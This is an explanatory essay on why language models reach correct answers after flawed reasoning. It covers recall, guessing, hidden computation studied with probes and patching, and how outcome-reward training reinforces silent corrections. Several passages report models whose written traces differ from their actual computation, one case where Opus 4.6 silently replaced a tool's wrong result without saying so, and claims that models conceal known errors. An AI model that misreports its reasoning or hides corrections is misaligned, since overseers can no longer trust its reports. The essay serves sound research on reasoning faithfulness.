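An equation with two unknowns usually has infinitely many solutions or none, so a question with a numerical answer suggests a special case, and 1 is the obvious guess. Claude found the correct pair by trial, reported that some alternatives had failed, and claimed that no other pair worked. One can prove this using the inequality x + y ≥ 2√(xy), where the two sides are equal only when x = y. Applied to each bracket, it shows that the left side of the equation is at least 2√(2a) × 4√b × 2√(2ab) = 32ab, with equality only when a = 1/2 and b = 1.

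Both traces may be accurate records of how the models got their answers. Recall is harder to spot because a model can give a remembered answer after writing a derivation that played no part in producing it.

### Multiplications with errors in the working

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues favoured recall as the explanation for right answers that followed wrong steps. Their models wrote out each multiplication in a fixed format. For 35 × 90, a model multiplies 35 by 0 and then by 9, one digit at a time, and writes down every digit and carried number. It then adds 0 × 1 and 315 × 10 to get 3,150. The fixed format let the researchers match each written value to a node in the graph of the true solution.

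They did this for GPT-4, which saw a few worked examples in its prompt, and for versions of GPT-3 they trained further on worked solutions. Restoration errors, where a wrong computation gives the correct value, were common in the logic puzzles and the number-picking problem but close to zero in multiplication. But 82.3 percent of the correct answers to 4-digit by 2-digit multiplications still had at least one error in the graph.

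These findings can both be true because the rate of restoration errors covers every node in every solution, whereas a right answer needs the correct value to return at only one node. Some operations, such as multiplying by zero, also give the right result from a wrong input.

Dziri and colleagues don't name the model behind the 82.3 percent, but they describe this problem size as unseen during training. That fits the GPT-3 model trained on worked solutions, since its multiplication examples went up to 3-digit by 2-digit. Another GPT-3 model, which they trained on questions and answers without steps, had seen problems of this size, and they couldn't have known what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on. The figure therefore describes an old model working on problems slightly larger than its training examples, where its accuracy fell sharply. The researchers don't report how many answers were correct,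 but if they rounded normally, 82.3 percent requires at least 62 correct answers.

The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained many multiplications with their answers but few with the intermediate steps. They tested 500 of the 810,000 multiplications of this size, and the model got at least 62 right, most of them after an error. For recall to explain these cases, the model would have to remember about a tenth of all 810,000 products.

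The model may instead have worked out parts of the answer directly from the question. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and knowing the first digits of both factors removes about 79 percent of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. Dziri and colleagues found that models do learn such patterns. If one of these digits was wrong in the written steps, the model could correct it without remembering the product. This wouldn't work as well for the middle digits, because knowing the most informative pair of digits removes only about 10 percent of the uncertainty about the second digit from either end.

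Some of the written errors may also have come from random sampling. The researchers used a top-p of 0.7, which can produce a wrong digit when the model is unsure.

The high rate of restoration errors in the number-picking problem has another possible explanation. In this problem, the model must pick numbers from a list such as 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 to get the highest total without picking two neighbours (here 3 and 5). Many nodes in the graph are comparisons, which can only be true or false. If wrong inputs imply "false" when the correct value is "true", any slip in the computation produces the correct value and counts as a restoration error. A slip in 170 − 30 could give many different numbers, only one of which is 150. Even a model that remembered nothing would therefore probably make more restoration errors in the number-picking problem than in multiplication.

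Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' hidden states, so they couldn't test any of these explanations directly. Their results are compatible with memorisation but don't establish it.

### What miracle steps suggest about memory

Mang and colleagues looked for the cause of such answers in Qwen3-4B-Outcome, a small model that they had trained with a reward for correct final answers only. The model wrote four solutions to each of 170 competition and school problems. Four annotators then examined the solutions and sorted the flaws in those with right answers into six kinds:

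| Kind of flaw | Example | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 | 26% |
| Numerical coincidence | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes | 22 | 17% |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all n | 21 | 16% |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 | 16% |
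| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 | 14% |
| Outcome irrelevance | Getting the wrong sign when only the absolute value matters | 15 | 11% |

Overgeneralisation and unverified assumptions are forms of guessing and together account for 39 of the 131 flaws. In these cases, the reader can usually see what the model based its guess on.

A miracle step gives the reader much less evidence of how the model got its answer. In one typical case, the model solves a wrong equation and gets x = −827, but the next line gives the correct value, x = 73. It's hard to see how anyone would guess 73 from the earlier work. Other miracle steps are easier to explain. In a problem about two unknown functions, the model fails twice and then writes the correct solution, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. These are among the simplest functions to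 try, so the model may have guessed them.

To test whether recall explained the miracle steps, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without writing any reasoning. They used a search procedure to list its 64 most probable answers and checked whether the correct one was among them. It was for 33 to 73 percent of samples, depending on the set of problems. The list included the correct answer for 83 percent of samples with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of samples with other flaws. They took this difference as a sign that the model had recalled the answer and failed to construct an argument for it.

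A list of 64 answers can easily include the correct one by chance, so finding it there is weak evidence of memory. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, a random list of 64 different numbers in that range will contain it 64 percent of the time. The 20-point gap between the two groups is more informative than either percentage, but it may not be reliable. If the groups were as small as in the table (21 miracle steps and 110 other flaws), chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in 20.

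Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation, and they mention other possible causes. The problems with miracle steps may have been simple enough for the network to solve without writing anything. Their answers may have been easy to guess, or the model may have estimated them. An arithmetic problem in Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, shows how well an estimate can work:

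$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

The correct value is about 8586.0004. Someone who ignored everything between the two squares would get 8586, which most graders would probably accept if they rounded to two decimal places.

### Telling the routes apart

Researchers can use four tests to help distinguish recall from guessing and from calculations that the model didn't write down. Each explanation predicts roughly the following results:

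| Test | If the model recalls the answer | If it guesses | If it calculates without writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use problems published after training | Right answers become rarer | Little change | Little change |
| Change the numbers | It gives the old answer | It is right if the guess still fits | It is usually right |
| Ask for the answer with no trace | It is right | It is right if the guess is obvious | It is right if the calculation is short |
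| Sample many solutions | It gives the same right answer most of the time | Answers vary unless one guess stands out | Most answers are right |

**Newer problems.** In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 percent higher on the 2024 problems than the human results predicted. QwQ 32B Preview scored about 40 percent higher, which the researchers take as a sign of extreme contamination. Yet it had only one confirmed shortcut in Arcuschin and colleagues' Putnam study. The competitions differ, but this suggests that a model can have seen many competition problems without often writing illogical shortcuts.

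A recently published problem may not be new. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 were already online in a similar form. Differences in difficulty can also distort comparisons between older and newer problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4 percent better on competition problems from before its training cutoff. All the models in that study did better on older International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but the results for some other olympiads were mixed or reversed.

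An average score is also weak evidence about any single answer. *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on training models with distracting text, argues that a score of 10.2 percent on AIME 2024 is a sign that the model hadn't reliably memorised complete solutions. But that score amounts to about three of the 30 problems, and the model could have remembered those three.

Testing a model on problems newer than its training data can't rule out guessing. For example, one problem on the 2024 Putnam exam was new, but its answer, n = 1, was easy to guess.

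A more direct test for recall is to show a model only the beginning of a problem. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 school problems. The model completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a set of problems published later, Qwen reproduced none of the endings and answered 2 percent correctly.

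This is strong evidence that the problems were in Qwen's training data, but it doesn't show that the model remembered the answers. In one example, a related Qwen model saw only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. The model could have recalled the question and then solved it by counting the divisors of 24 other than 1. Given the first 80 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also reproduced the endings of 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. These were published after the model, so some endings must be predictable from that much text.

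Qwen's replies often contained coherent reasoning, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data included full solutions. If so, recall can produce sound reasoning as well as a miracle step. Wu and colleagues report similar results for the Qwen3 models, and two of the four sources of Mang and colleagues' problems were MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Memory is therefore a plausible explanation for some of Qwen3-4B-Outcome's miracle steps.

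A small change to a problem can greatly change its answer. In the 2024 Putnam problem, 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive integer solutions only for n = 1. If the 4 becomes a 5, a = b = c = 1 is a solution for every n. A model that answered n = 1 to the new version could be recalling the old answer or guessing again from the equation's resemblance to Fermat's last theorem, so the test wouldn't distinguish recall from guessing.

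A right answer to a changed version of a problem would rule out simple recall of the original answer, but not recall of the method. Balunovic and colleagues point out that altered problems still rely on the same patterns of reasoning as the originals. Changing the numbers can also make a problem harder, in which case a wrong answer wouldn't show that the model had relied on memory to solve the original.

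Wu and colleagues avoided old problems by generating random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. At least in its standard chat format, Qwen2.5 became gradually less accurate as the number of steps increased, as one would expect from a model that has to calculate. Random arithmetic is a good way to exclude recall, but it can't show whether a model recalled the answer to a particular competition problem.

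If a model gives the right answer without writing any reasoning, it doesn't need written reasoning to reach that answer. Mang and colleagues' experiment shows that it may have recalled the answer, guessed it or calculated it without writing the steps. Repeating the test with new numbers in the problems would help distinguish recall from calculation, because recall should fail while short calculations should still work. A wrong answer given without reasoning doesn't rule out recall, because the model may remember the answer but produce it only after its own writing has brought up the right context.

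A model that remembers an answer should give it often when it repeats the problem, even if the steps before the answer vary. But a frequent answer isn't necessarily remembered, because a model can also repeat an obvious guess or a reliable calculation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated Putnam problems, most of the shortcuts it took led to wrong answers, which looks more like guessing than remembering.

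Mang and colleagues estimated the chance that Qwen3-4B-Outcome would get at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem. The estimate was about 58 percent when they counted only final answers, but 26.7 percent when Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to accept the reasoning. Gemini had wrongly rejected 93 of 555 valid solutions in an earlier check, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.

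AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random each time would have a

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 64\%$$

chance of being right at least once.

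## What the network computes that the text does not show

A right answer can also come from a value that the network calculated but didn't write, such as 180 in the pens problem, where it wrote 170. This can explain the answer of 150 only if the network holds the correct value when it writes the wrong one, and the answer then depends on the correct value. There is good evidence of the first condition for simple sums, but testing the second needs a different kind of experiment.

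### Reading a hidden value and changing it

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from hidden states. To look for the product in the pens problem, researchers would run the network on many multiplications, save the hidden state at each equals sign and train the probe to predict the product from that state. If the probe also works on new multiplications, the hidden states contain information about the product that a simple calculation can extract. But the probe isn't part of the network, so its success doesn't show that any later layer uses that information.

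An *attribution graph* maps the steps by which a network may have got from a prompt to one particular output. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the method, builds a "replacement model" by swapping some of the network's components for ones that are easier to interpret. These new components contain features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The graph shows how much the active features contributed to each other and to the output. Because the replacement model only approximates the network, the graph is a hypothesis about what the network did.

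In *activation patching*, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a network into another and check whether the output changes. Suppose a model answers "12 × 15 − 30 =" with 150 and writes no steps. Researchers could also run it on "12 × 16 − 30 =", take the hidden state that seems to hold the product, 192, and put it where the first run had 180. If the answer changes to 162, the network was using the hidden product. If it stays at 150, the network may have ignored that product or had another copy of it elsewhere.

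Only an intervention of this kind can show that a network used a value, because a probe can detect a value whether or not the answer depends on it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving a passage in Spanish. They could read the word "Spanish" from the hidden states in every task. They then replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must have been using some other information about the language for that task, even though the word "Spanish" was just as readable.

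### Two calculations at once in 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic made an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adding 36 and 59. The graph shows two parallel routes in one forward pass. One route estimates the size of the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

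When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph contains no such procedure, so a model can evidently do a calculation without being able to describe it.

The researchers also tested the last-digit route with an intervention. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in many other texts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There the model has to predict the citation's year, 1995, which is 36 more than 1959. When they replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so at least in this text, the network was using the feature to get the last digit.

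In another case, the graph showed that the model had worked out a written step from the answer. Haiku had to calculate 5 × cos(23423), which it can't do without a tool, and the prompt mentioned that a person had got 4. The written reasoning goes from a cosine of 0.8 to the answer 4, but according to the graph, Haiku got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for either 4 or 5 moved the reply away from 0.8.

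A network that adds along two routes can get one part of a sum right and another part wrong. If Haiku's estimate were too low by 10, for example, it might write 85, with the correct last digit. The mistakes of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, fit this pattern. It got 3,329 of about 320,000 three-digit additions wrong. Nearly all of these answers had a wrong hundreds digit, but only about 16 percent had a wrong last digit. Gemma may still add differently from Haiku.

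### The correct digit behind a wrong one

The Gemma figures come from *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, in which Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested whether the correct result can be read from the model's hidden states when it is about to write a wrong one. They chose 800 additions of two three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. Gemma got the hundreds digit wrong in about half. At each of the 26 layers, they took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before Gemma wrote the first digit of the result. On these states, they trained one set of probes to predict the hundreds digit Gemma would write and another to predict the correct one.

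They tried several types of probe. One that assumed the digits lie along a straight line failed. Another placed them around a circle, because the hidden states for different digits seemed to form a ring in the later layers. This probe learns two lists of numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and converts a hidden state $x$ into an angle and then a digit:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\operatorname{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x).$$

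The circular probe places the ten digits around one full turn. Probe accuracy rose with depth and levelled off in the last few layers. In those layers, the circular probe and two other, more flexible types predicted the digit Gemma output about 92 percent of the time and the correct digit more than 90 percent of the time.

The second result matters most for silent correction because it shows that a probe could usually find the correct digit even when Gemma wrote a wrong one. Gemma wrote the wrong digit in about half of the sums, so a probe that could read only Gemma's output would have been right about half the time. To exceed 90 percent overall, a probe must have found the correct digit in at least about 80 percent of the sums that Gemma got wrong.

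The probe might have done the addition itself, since the hidden states also contain the two numbers to add. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could read each digit of both numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. Probes at that layer couldn't predict the correct sum well, so access to the two numbers wasn't enough. But a probe in a later layer could still finish a calculation that the network had only partly done. Sun and colleagues think this is more plausible than the hidden states containing a clean copy of the right answer. They suggest that the probe learns to refine partial, noisy information about the result.

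They then tested written reasoning instead of bare sums, using GSM8K problems that need only addition, with new three-digit numbers. Gemma wrote each step as an equation in a fixed format, and the researchers probed the hidden state at the equals sign. In another test, Gemma wrote its steps in ordinary prose. The table gives the approximate accuracy of the best probes. The last column covers probes that predict whether Gemma's digit will be right, and guessing would score about 50 percent on that task.

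| What Gemma writes | Gemma's own digit | Correct digit | Whether Gemma will be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sums | 92% | over 90% | 90–95% |
| Steps in a fixed format | 92% | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| Steps in prose | 87% | 69% | 72% |

The probes had much more trouble reading the correct digit when the model wrote in prose, as models normally do in their traces. Some of this drop may come from the test, because Sun and colleagues trained the probes they used on prose only on bare sums. But probes trained the same way predicted Gemma's errors about 85 percent of the time in one test with the fixed format.

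The researchers also used a probe to help Gemma correct itself. When the probe flagged a step, they added a message saying that the step looked suspicious and had Gemma redo the equation. With the best messages, Gemma corrected 21 (11.8 percent) of the 178 wrong steps that the probe flagged. A correct digit that a probe can read may therefore be of little use to the model.

One published problem asks for the total of 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour. The correct total is 2,645, but Gemma answered 2,745. This error in the hundreds digit is the kind the probes are meant to detect, and it remained in the final answer. Sun and colleagues don't report how often a correct digit in the hidden states leads to a right answer later in the trace. They also didn't change the hidden states, so their results can't show whether Gemma ever uses the correct digit after writing a wrong one.

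### A signal that predicts wrong answers

A network might also encode that something is wrong without encoding the correct value. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote solutions to MATH-500 problems, and a probe used the hidden state at the end of each trace to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

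The researchers report the results as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen wrong trace higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The headline figure of 0.95 is for one model, Qwen2.5-3B. Across the nine models, AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 in cross-validation, which tests the probe on problems left out of its training. Some of these values may be too high, because the researchers also used them to choose the best layer. For the smallest model, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.72 on a separate set of problems.

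The 72-billion-parameter model has the highest value, but this value is also the hardest to interpret. The model answered only 33 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 53 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The experiments limited trace length, so the large model may often have run out of space before giving an answer. A probe could easily detect that a trace had stopped mid-calculation without detecting any errors in the reasoning.

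Yuan and colleagues argue that the models know about their errors and conceal them. The 3-billion-parameter model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, averaging 4.55 for its wrong traces and 4.87 for its correct ones. In one trace, a farmer's cows give 260 litres of milk a day, and the model calculates a week's milk as 260 × 30 = 7,800. The probe gave this trace an error score of 0.932 out of 1, but the model rated its confidence as 5.

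The probe's AUROC was already 0.79 after the first step. A classifier that used only the words of that step reached 0.59, and the researchers treat the gap as information missing from the text. But this classifier uses word frequencies and can't check reasoning. It would probably miss the mistake about the milk, although any reader can see that a week doesn't have 30 days.

A signal in the first step may only indicate that the problem is hard, since the model can't detect a mistake that it doesn't make until the fourth. To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. In the 3-billion-parameter model, wrong traces had an average score of 0.48 and correct ones 0.28, so the signal in that model reflects more than difficulty. The gap almost disappeared in the 14-billion-parameter model (0.50 and 0.45). In the one reasoning model, correct traces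 scored slightly higher than wrong ones, but the comparison covered only 14 problems.

### Diagnostic or causal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. They had the models write several solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions per problem, this method gave the smaller model 62 percent accuracy, while taking the most common answer gave 75 percent. Asking the models to review and correct their solutions lowered accuracy by 3 points. Subtracting the probe's "error direction" from the hidden states as a model wrote changed accuracy by −6 to +4 points.

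The last test was activation patching, on problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. The researchers mixed hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt:

$$h' = (1 - \alpha)\,h_{\text{wrong}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{correct}}.$$

With equal parts of each (α = 0.5), accuracy fell from 65 to 0 percent in the smaller model and from 33 to 7 percent in the larger one, and the output became incoherent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal, and compare it to a thermometer.

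The patching result only weakly supports this conclusion. Two traces for the same problem use different words in different places, so a mixture of their hidden states may not correspond to any meaningful text. An intervention that leaves the model unable to write coherently can't show what the error signal does during normal operation. One result is even evidence against the conclusion, since subtracting the error direction on the same problems raised the larger model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent. But all of that model's percentages in this test would fit a sample of 15 problems, so this may be a rise from five right answers to seven, which could easily be chance.

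Even so, the study suggests that a network can register an error without silently correcting it. Many of the wrong traces had a high error score, and every one of them ended in a wrong answer. The main result also comes from the end of the trace, after the model has given its answer, so the signal measured there cannot affect that answer.

But the study can't rule out that such a signal sometimes leads to a correction, because its labels record only whether the final answer was wrong. If a model wrote a mistake, detected it and silently corrected it, the trace would count as correct. Measuring how often this happens would require labels for the individual steps, including whether each mistake was corrected or carried forward.

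### Swapping hidden intermediate values

Gurnee and colleagues come closer to showing that networks use values they haven't written. They measure how a small change to a hidden state at layer $\ell$ would, on average, change the last layer's hidden states at the same position and later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

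The average is taken across a thousand ordinary texts. Combining it with the network's own method of turning its last layer into word probabilities gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in the hidden states. A state that points strongly in the direction for "spider" tends to make the model write "spider", either as the next word or later. The researchers can swap two words in a hidden state by exchanging how strongly it points in each word's direction.

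Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but researchers could read it in the network's middle layers. When they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, swapping the intermediate concept produced the intended new answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, which suggests that the network was using "spider" to find the 8 and that the swap didn't simply insert a 6.

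Hidden arithmetic can take several steps. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 ranked first in the readings at successively later layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the layers where each value mattered.

A network can compute one thing even while it writes about an unrelated subject. In another test, a model was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the researchers could read "nine" in the hidden states and then "seven" in later layers. But the painting sentence contained no competing number, whereas in a silent correction the wrong value is in the text and available to every later forward pass.

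In one of their case studies, a tool returned an incorrect result to Opus 4.6, and the model used the correct value instead without mentioning the change. The researchers could read the word "secret" in the hidden states immediately after the wrong result. This resembles a silent correction, except that the mistake came from a tool rather than the model's own reasoning. The researchers only read the hidden states here, and the words they report relate to concealment, so the case doesn't show where the correct value came from.

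Swapping numbers may also be harder than swapping animals. In a test of how well they carry over to different questions, swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The network may handle small numbers in some other way, or the directions for number words may not match its representation of them. Number swaps did work in a task about the length of a line of text, where exchanging the forties for the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

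### How much a network can solve without writing

A hidden value can replace a wrong written one only if the network can compute it without written steps. Models can usually do this for single sums. Even Gemma 2 2B gets about 98 percent of three-digit additions right when it writes only the result. On the addition-only word problems, it got 94.1 percent of the correctly formatted steps right but solved only 29.6 percent of the problems, partly because of formatting mistakes.

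Gurnee and colleagues tested how much Sonnet 4.5 relies on hidden intermediate concepts by removing the ten most active word directions at each position, across a range of layers. This damaged its answers to GSM8K problems much more when it answered directly than when it wrote out its reasoning. They interpret this to mean that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them internally. If so, a model that writes out its steps may depend less on hidden values than its performance without written reasoning would suggest.

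Most current models can probably also compute a single product such as 12 × 15 this way. It is much less clear that a network could compute the length of 28 in the Putnam geometry trace this way. None of these studies measured hidden calculation on competition problems.

### The experiment that is missing

To show that a hidden value caused a silent correction, researchers would have to change that value while leaving the wrong one in the text. Suppose a problem requires multiplying 12 by 15 and subtracting 30, and a model has written "12 × 15 = 170" but is about to give the correct answer, 150. The researchers find 180 in the hidden state at the equals sign and change it to 190. If the answer becomes 160, the model was using the hidden value. If it becomes 140, the model used the written 170. If it stays at 150, the model may have recomputed the product from the question, used another copy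 of the 180 or retrieved a stored answer.

No published study seems to have done this with a hidden intermediate value. Related experiments change only the text or only the hidden states. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) corrects or alters a written intermediate result, such as a list of scores, and checks whether the model's decision changes to match. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) changes individual hidden steps, but in models that reason in hidden states instead of words, so they have no written steps for the hidden ones to contradict. The introspection experiment with the inserted word comes closer because it changed earlier hidden states and left the text unchanged, but the reply it affected wasn't the result of a calculation.

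No study appears to have followed a silent correction in an unedited trace all the way from the computation behind the wrong step to the source of the right answer. Researchers could already attempt this, because two of the five models that Arcuschin and colleagues searched, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, are openly available. A model's hidden states depend only on the text, so researchers could feed a flagged trace back into the model that wrote it and recover essentially the same states. They would first have to read the flagged traces to find the real silent corrections, and then find the correct value in the hidden states before they could change it.

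## Why training on final answers leaves wrong steps in place

Most reasoning models learn to write long traces through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A program can compute this reward easily by comparing two numbers, but it can't easily check whether an argument in prose is valid.

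Suppose a model attempts the pens problem four times:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 180. 180 − 30 = 150. | 1 | +1 |
| 12 × 15 = 170. Answer: 150. | 1 | +1 |
| 12 × 15 = 170. 170 − 30 = 140. | 0 | −1 |
| 12 × 15 = 170. 170 − 30 = 140. | 0 | −1 |

The last column comes from GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek-R1. It compares each reward $R$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group, which are both 0.5 here:

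$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The silent correction earns the same reward as the valid solution. The wrong product still becomes less likely overall, because 170 appears in one rewarded attempt and two penalised ones. But once the model has written 170, training pushes it towards "Answer: 150" and away from 140, the answer that 170 implies. An outcome reward can therefore discourage mistakes and also train a model not to carry the mistakes it does make through to its answer. Acknowledging that the 170 was wrong would not increase the reward.

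### Solving mazes with irrelevant traces

A model can even learn to give right answers without writing any valid trace. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They solved each maze with A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded a trace of the cells it queued to explore and the cells it finished exploring, with their distances. A* follows exact rules, so a simple program can check every line of a trace.

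The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from solutions alone and some from correct traces followed by solutions. Others learned from "swapped" traces, where each maze kept its own solution but was paired with the trace from a different maze. The table gives the percentage of test mazes that each model solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
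|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Same kind | not reported | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Cave-like | not reported | 62.1 | 95.4 |

None of the traces from the swapped models was valid for its maze. The traces they were trained on had nothing to do with the maze, so the models can't have learned to find the path from what they wrote. They must have worked it out from the maze in the prompt, using hidden states. The long trace may have helped by giving the network more forward passes, or it may only have made training more effective. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

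Models trained only on correct traces also sometimes found correct paths after writing invalid traces. This was rare on mazes like those in training, where 97.7 percent of the loop-free model's correct paths came after a valid trace. For another model, trained on fewer mazes, the share fell to 51.8 percent on the mazes that needed the longest searches.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained the models further with an outcome reward for correct paths. The loop-free model solved more mazes (89.6 percent) and its traces stayed valid. The model trained on random walls went from 56.2 to 89.1 percent correct, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. Multiplying these figures shows that all of the improvement came from correct paths with invalid traces, which rose from about 11 to 50 percent of all responses. Correct paths with valid traces fell from about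 46 to 39 percent.

A single error in a trace of thousands of tokens is enough to make it "invalid." The error that increased most was marking a cell as explored without first putting it on the list. A trace with that error might still describe most of a sensible search, unlike the swapped traces.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, argues that this result is unsurprising because most training of this kind ignores the trace's content. The paper draws on the same maze experiments, so it isn't an independent replication.

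### From small maze models to large language models

These models learned a single task from scratch, whereas large language models start from a vast amount of text in which the steps usually support the conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues came closer to that situation by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 loop-free mazes. It solved at least 98 percent of similar mazes whether it trained on solutions alone, correct traces or swapped traces. On mazes with longer corridors, it solved 78.2 percent after training on solutions alone, 99.3 percent with correct traces and 76.6 percent with swapped traces.

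The researchers consider these results largely consistent with those of the small models, because training on the swapped traces greatly improved on the original model's 1.3 percent. But training on solutions alone helped just as much, so irrelevant traces gave the larger model no benefit over writing no trace. Correct traces did help it a lot on the mazes with longer corridors.

Other evidence suggests that large models use what they write. Reasoning models did much worse on mathematics when He and colleagues shuffled the tokens of their traces, and errors planted in traces often change the answers. The maze experiments prove that a network can be trained to write steps that differ from its actual computation, but they give little indication of how often general models do this.

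### When outcome rewards favour valid traces

Outcome rewards can also make valid reasoning more common. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a mathematical argument for this. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with a valid trace, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after a valid trace and $\beta$ the chance after an invalid one. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

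$$\text{valid: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{invalid: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If valid traces lead to right answers more often than invalid ones ($\alpha > \beta$), valid traces gain on average and invalid ones lose. In the pens example, $p$ is 1/4, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 1/3, so the average is +1 for valid traces and −1/3 for invalid ones.

That −1/3 is an average over three attempts, including the silent correction, which has an advantage of +1. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, but their proof doesn't show this. In the pens example $\beta$ would rise, because the update makes 150 more likely after 170. They acknowledge that training could reinforce a bad habit that happens to produce right answers.

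The maze model trained on random walls is a counterexample to the broader conclusion. Its published results imply that, before training with the outcome reward, about 97 percent of valid traces led to a correct path, compared with about 10 percent of invalid traces. The condition $\alpha > \beta$ therefore held by a wide margin, yet valid traces fell from 39.7 to 32.8 percent of all responses. One possible reason, which the proof doesn't account for, is that all traces share the same network parameters, so an update that reinforces one trace can also change the others.

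Wen and colleagues also tested the idea on real models. The usual measure, Pass@K, estimates the chance of at least one right answer in K attempts. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the reasoning is correct and complete as well. If $D$ of $G$ sampled attempts meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}.$$

Pass@K has the same formula, with the number of right answers in place of $D$. In the pens example, two of the four attempts have the right answer and one of those has valid reasoning, so Pass@2 is 5/6 and CoT-Pass@2 is 1/2.

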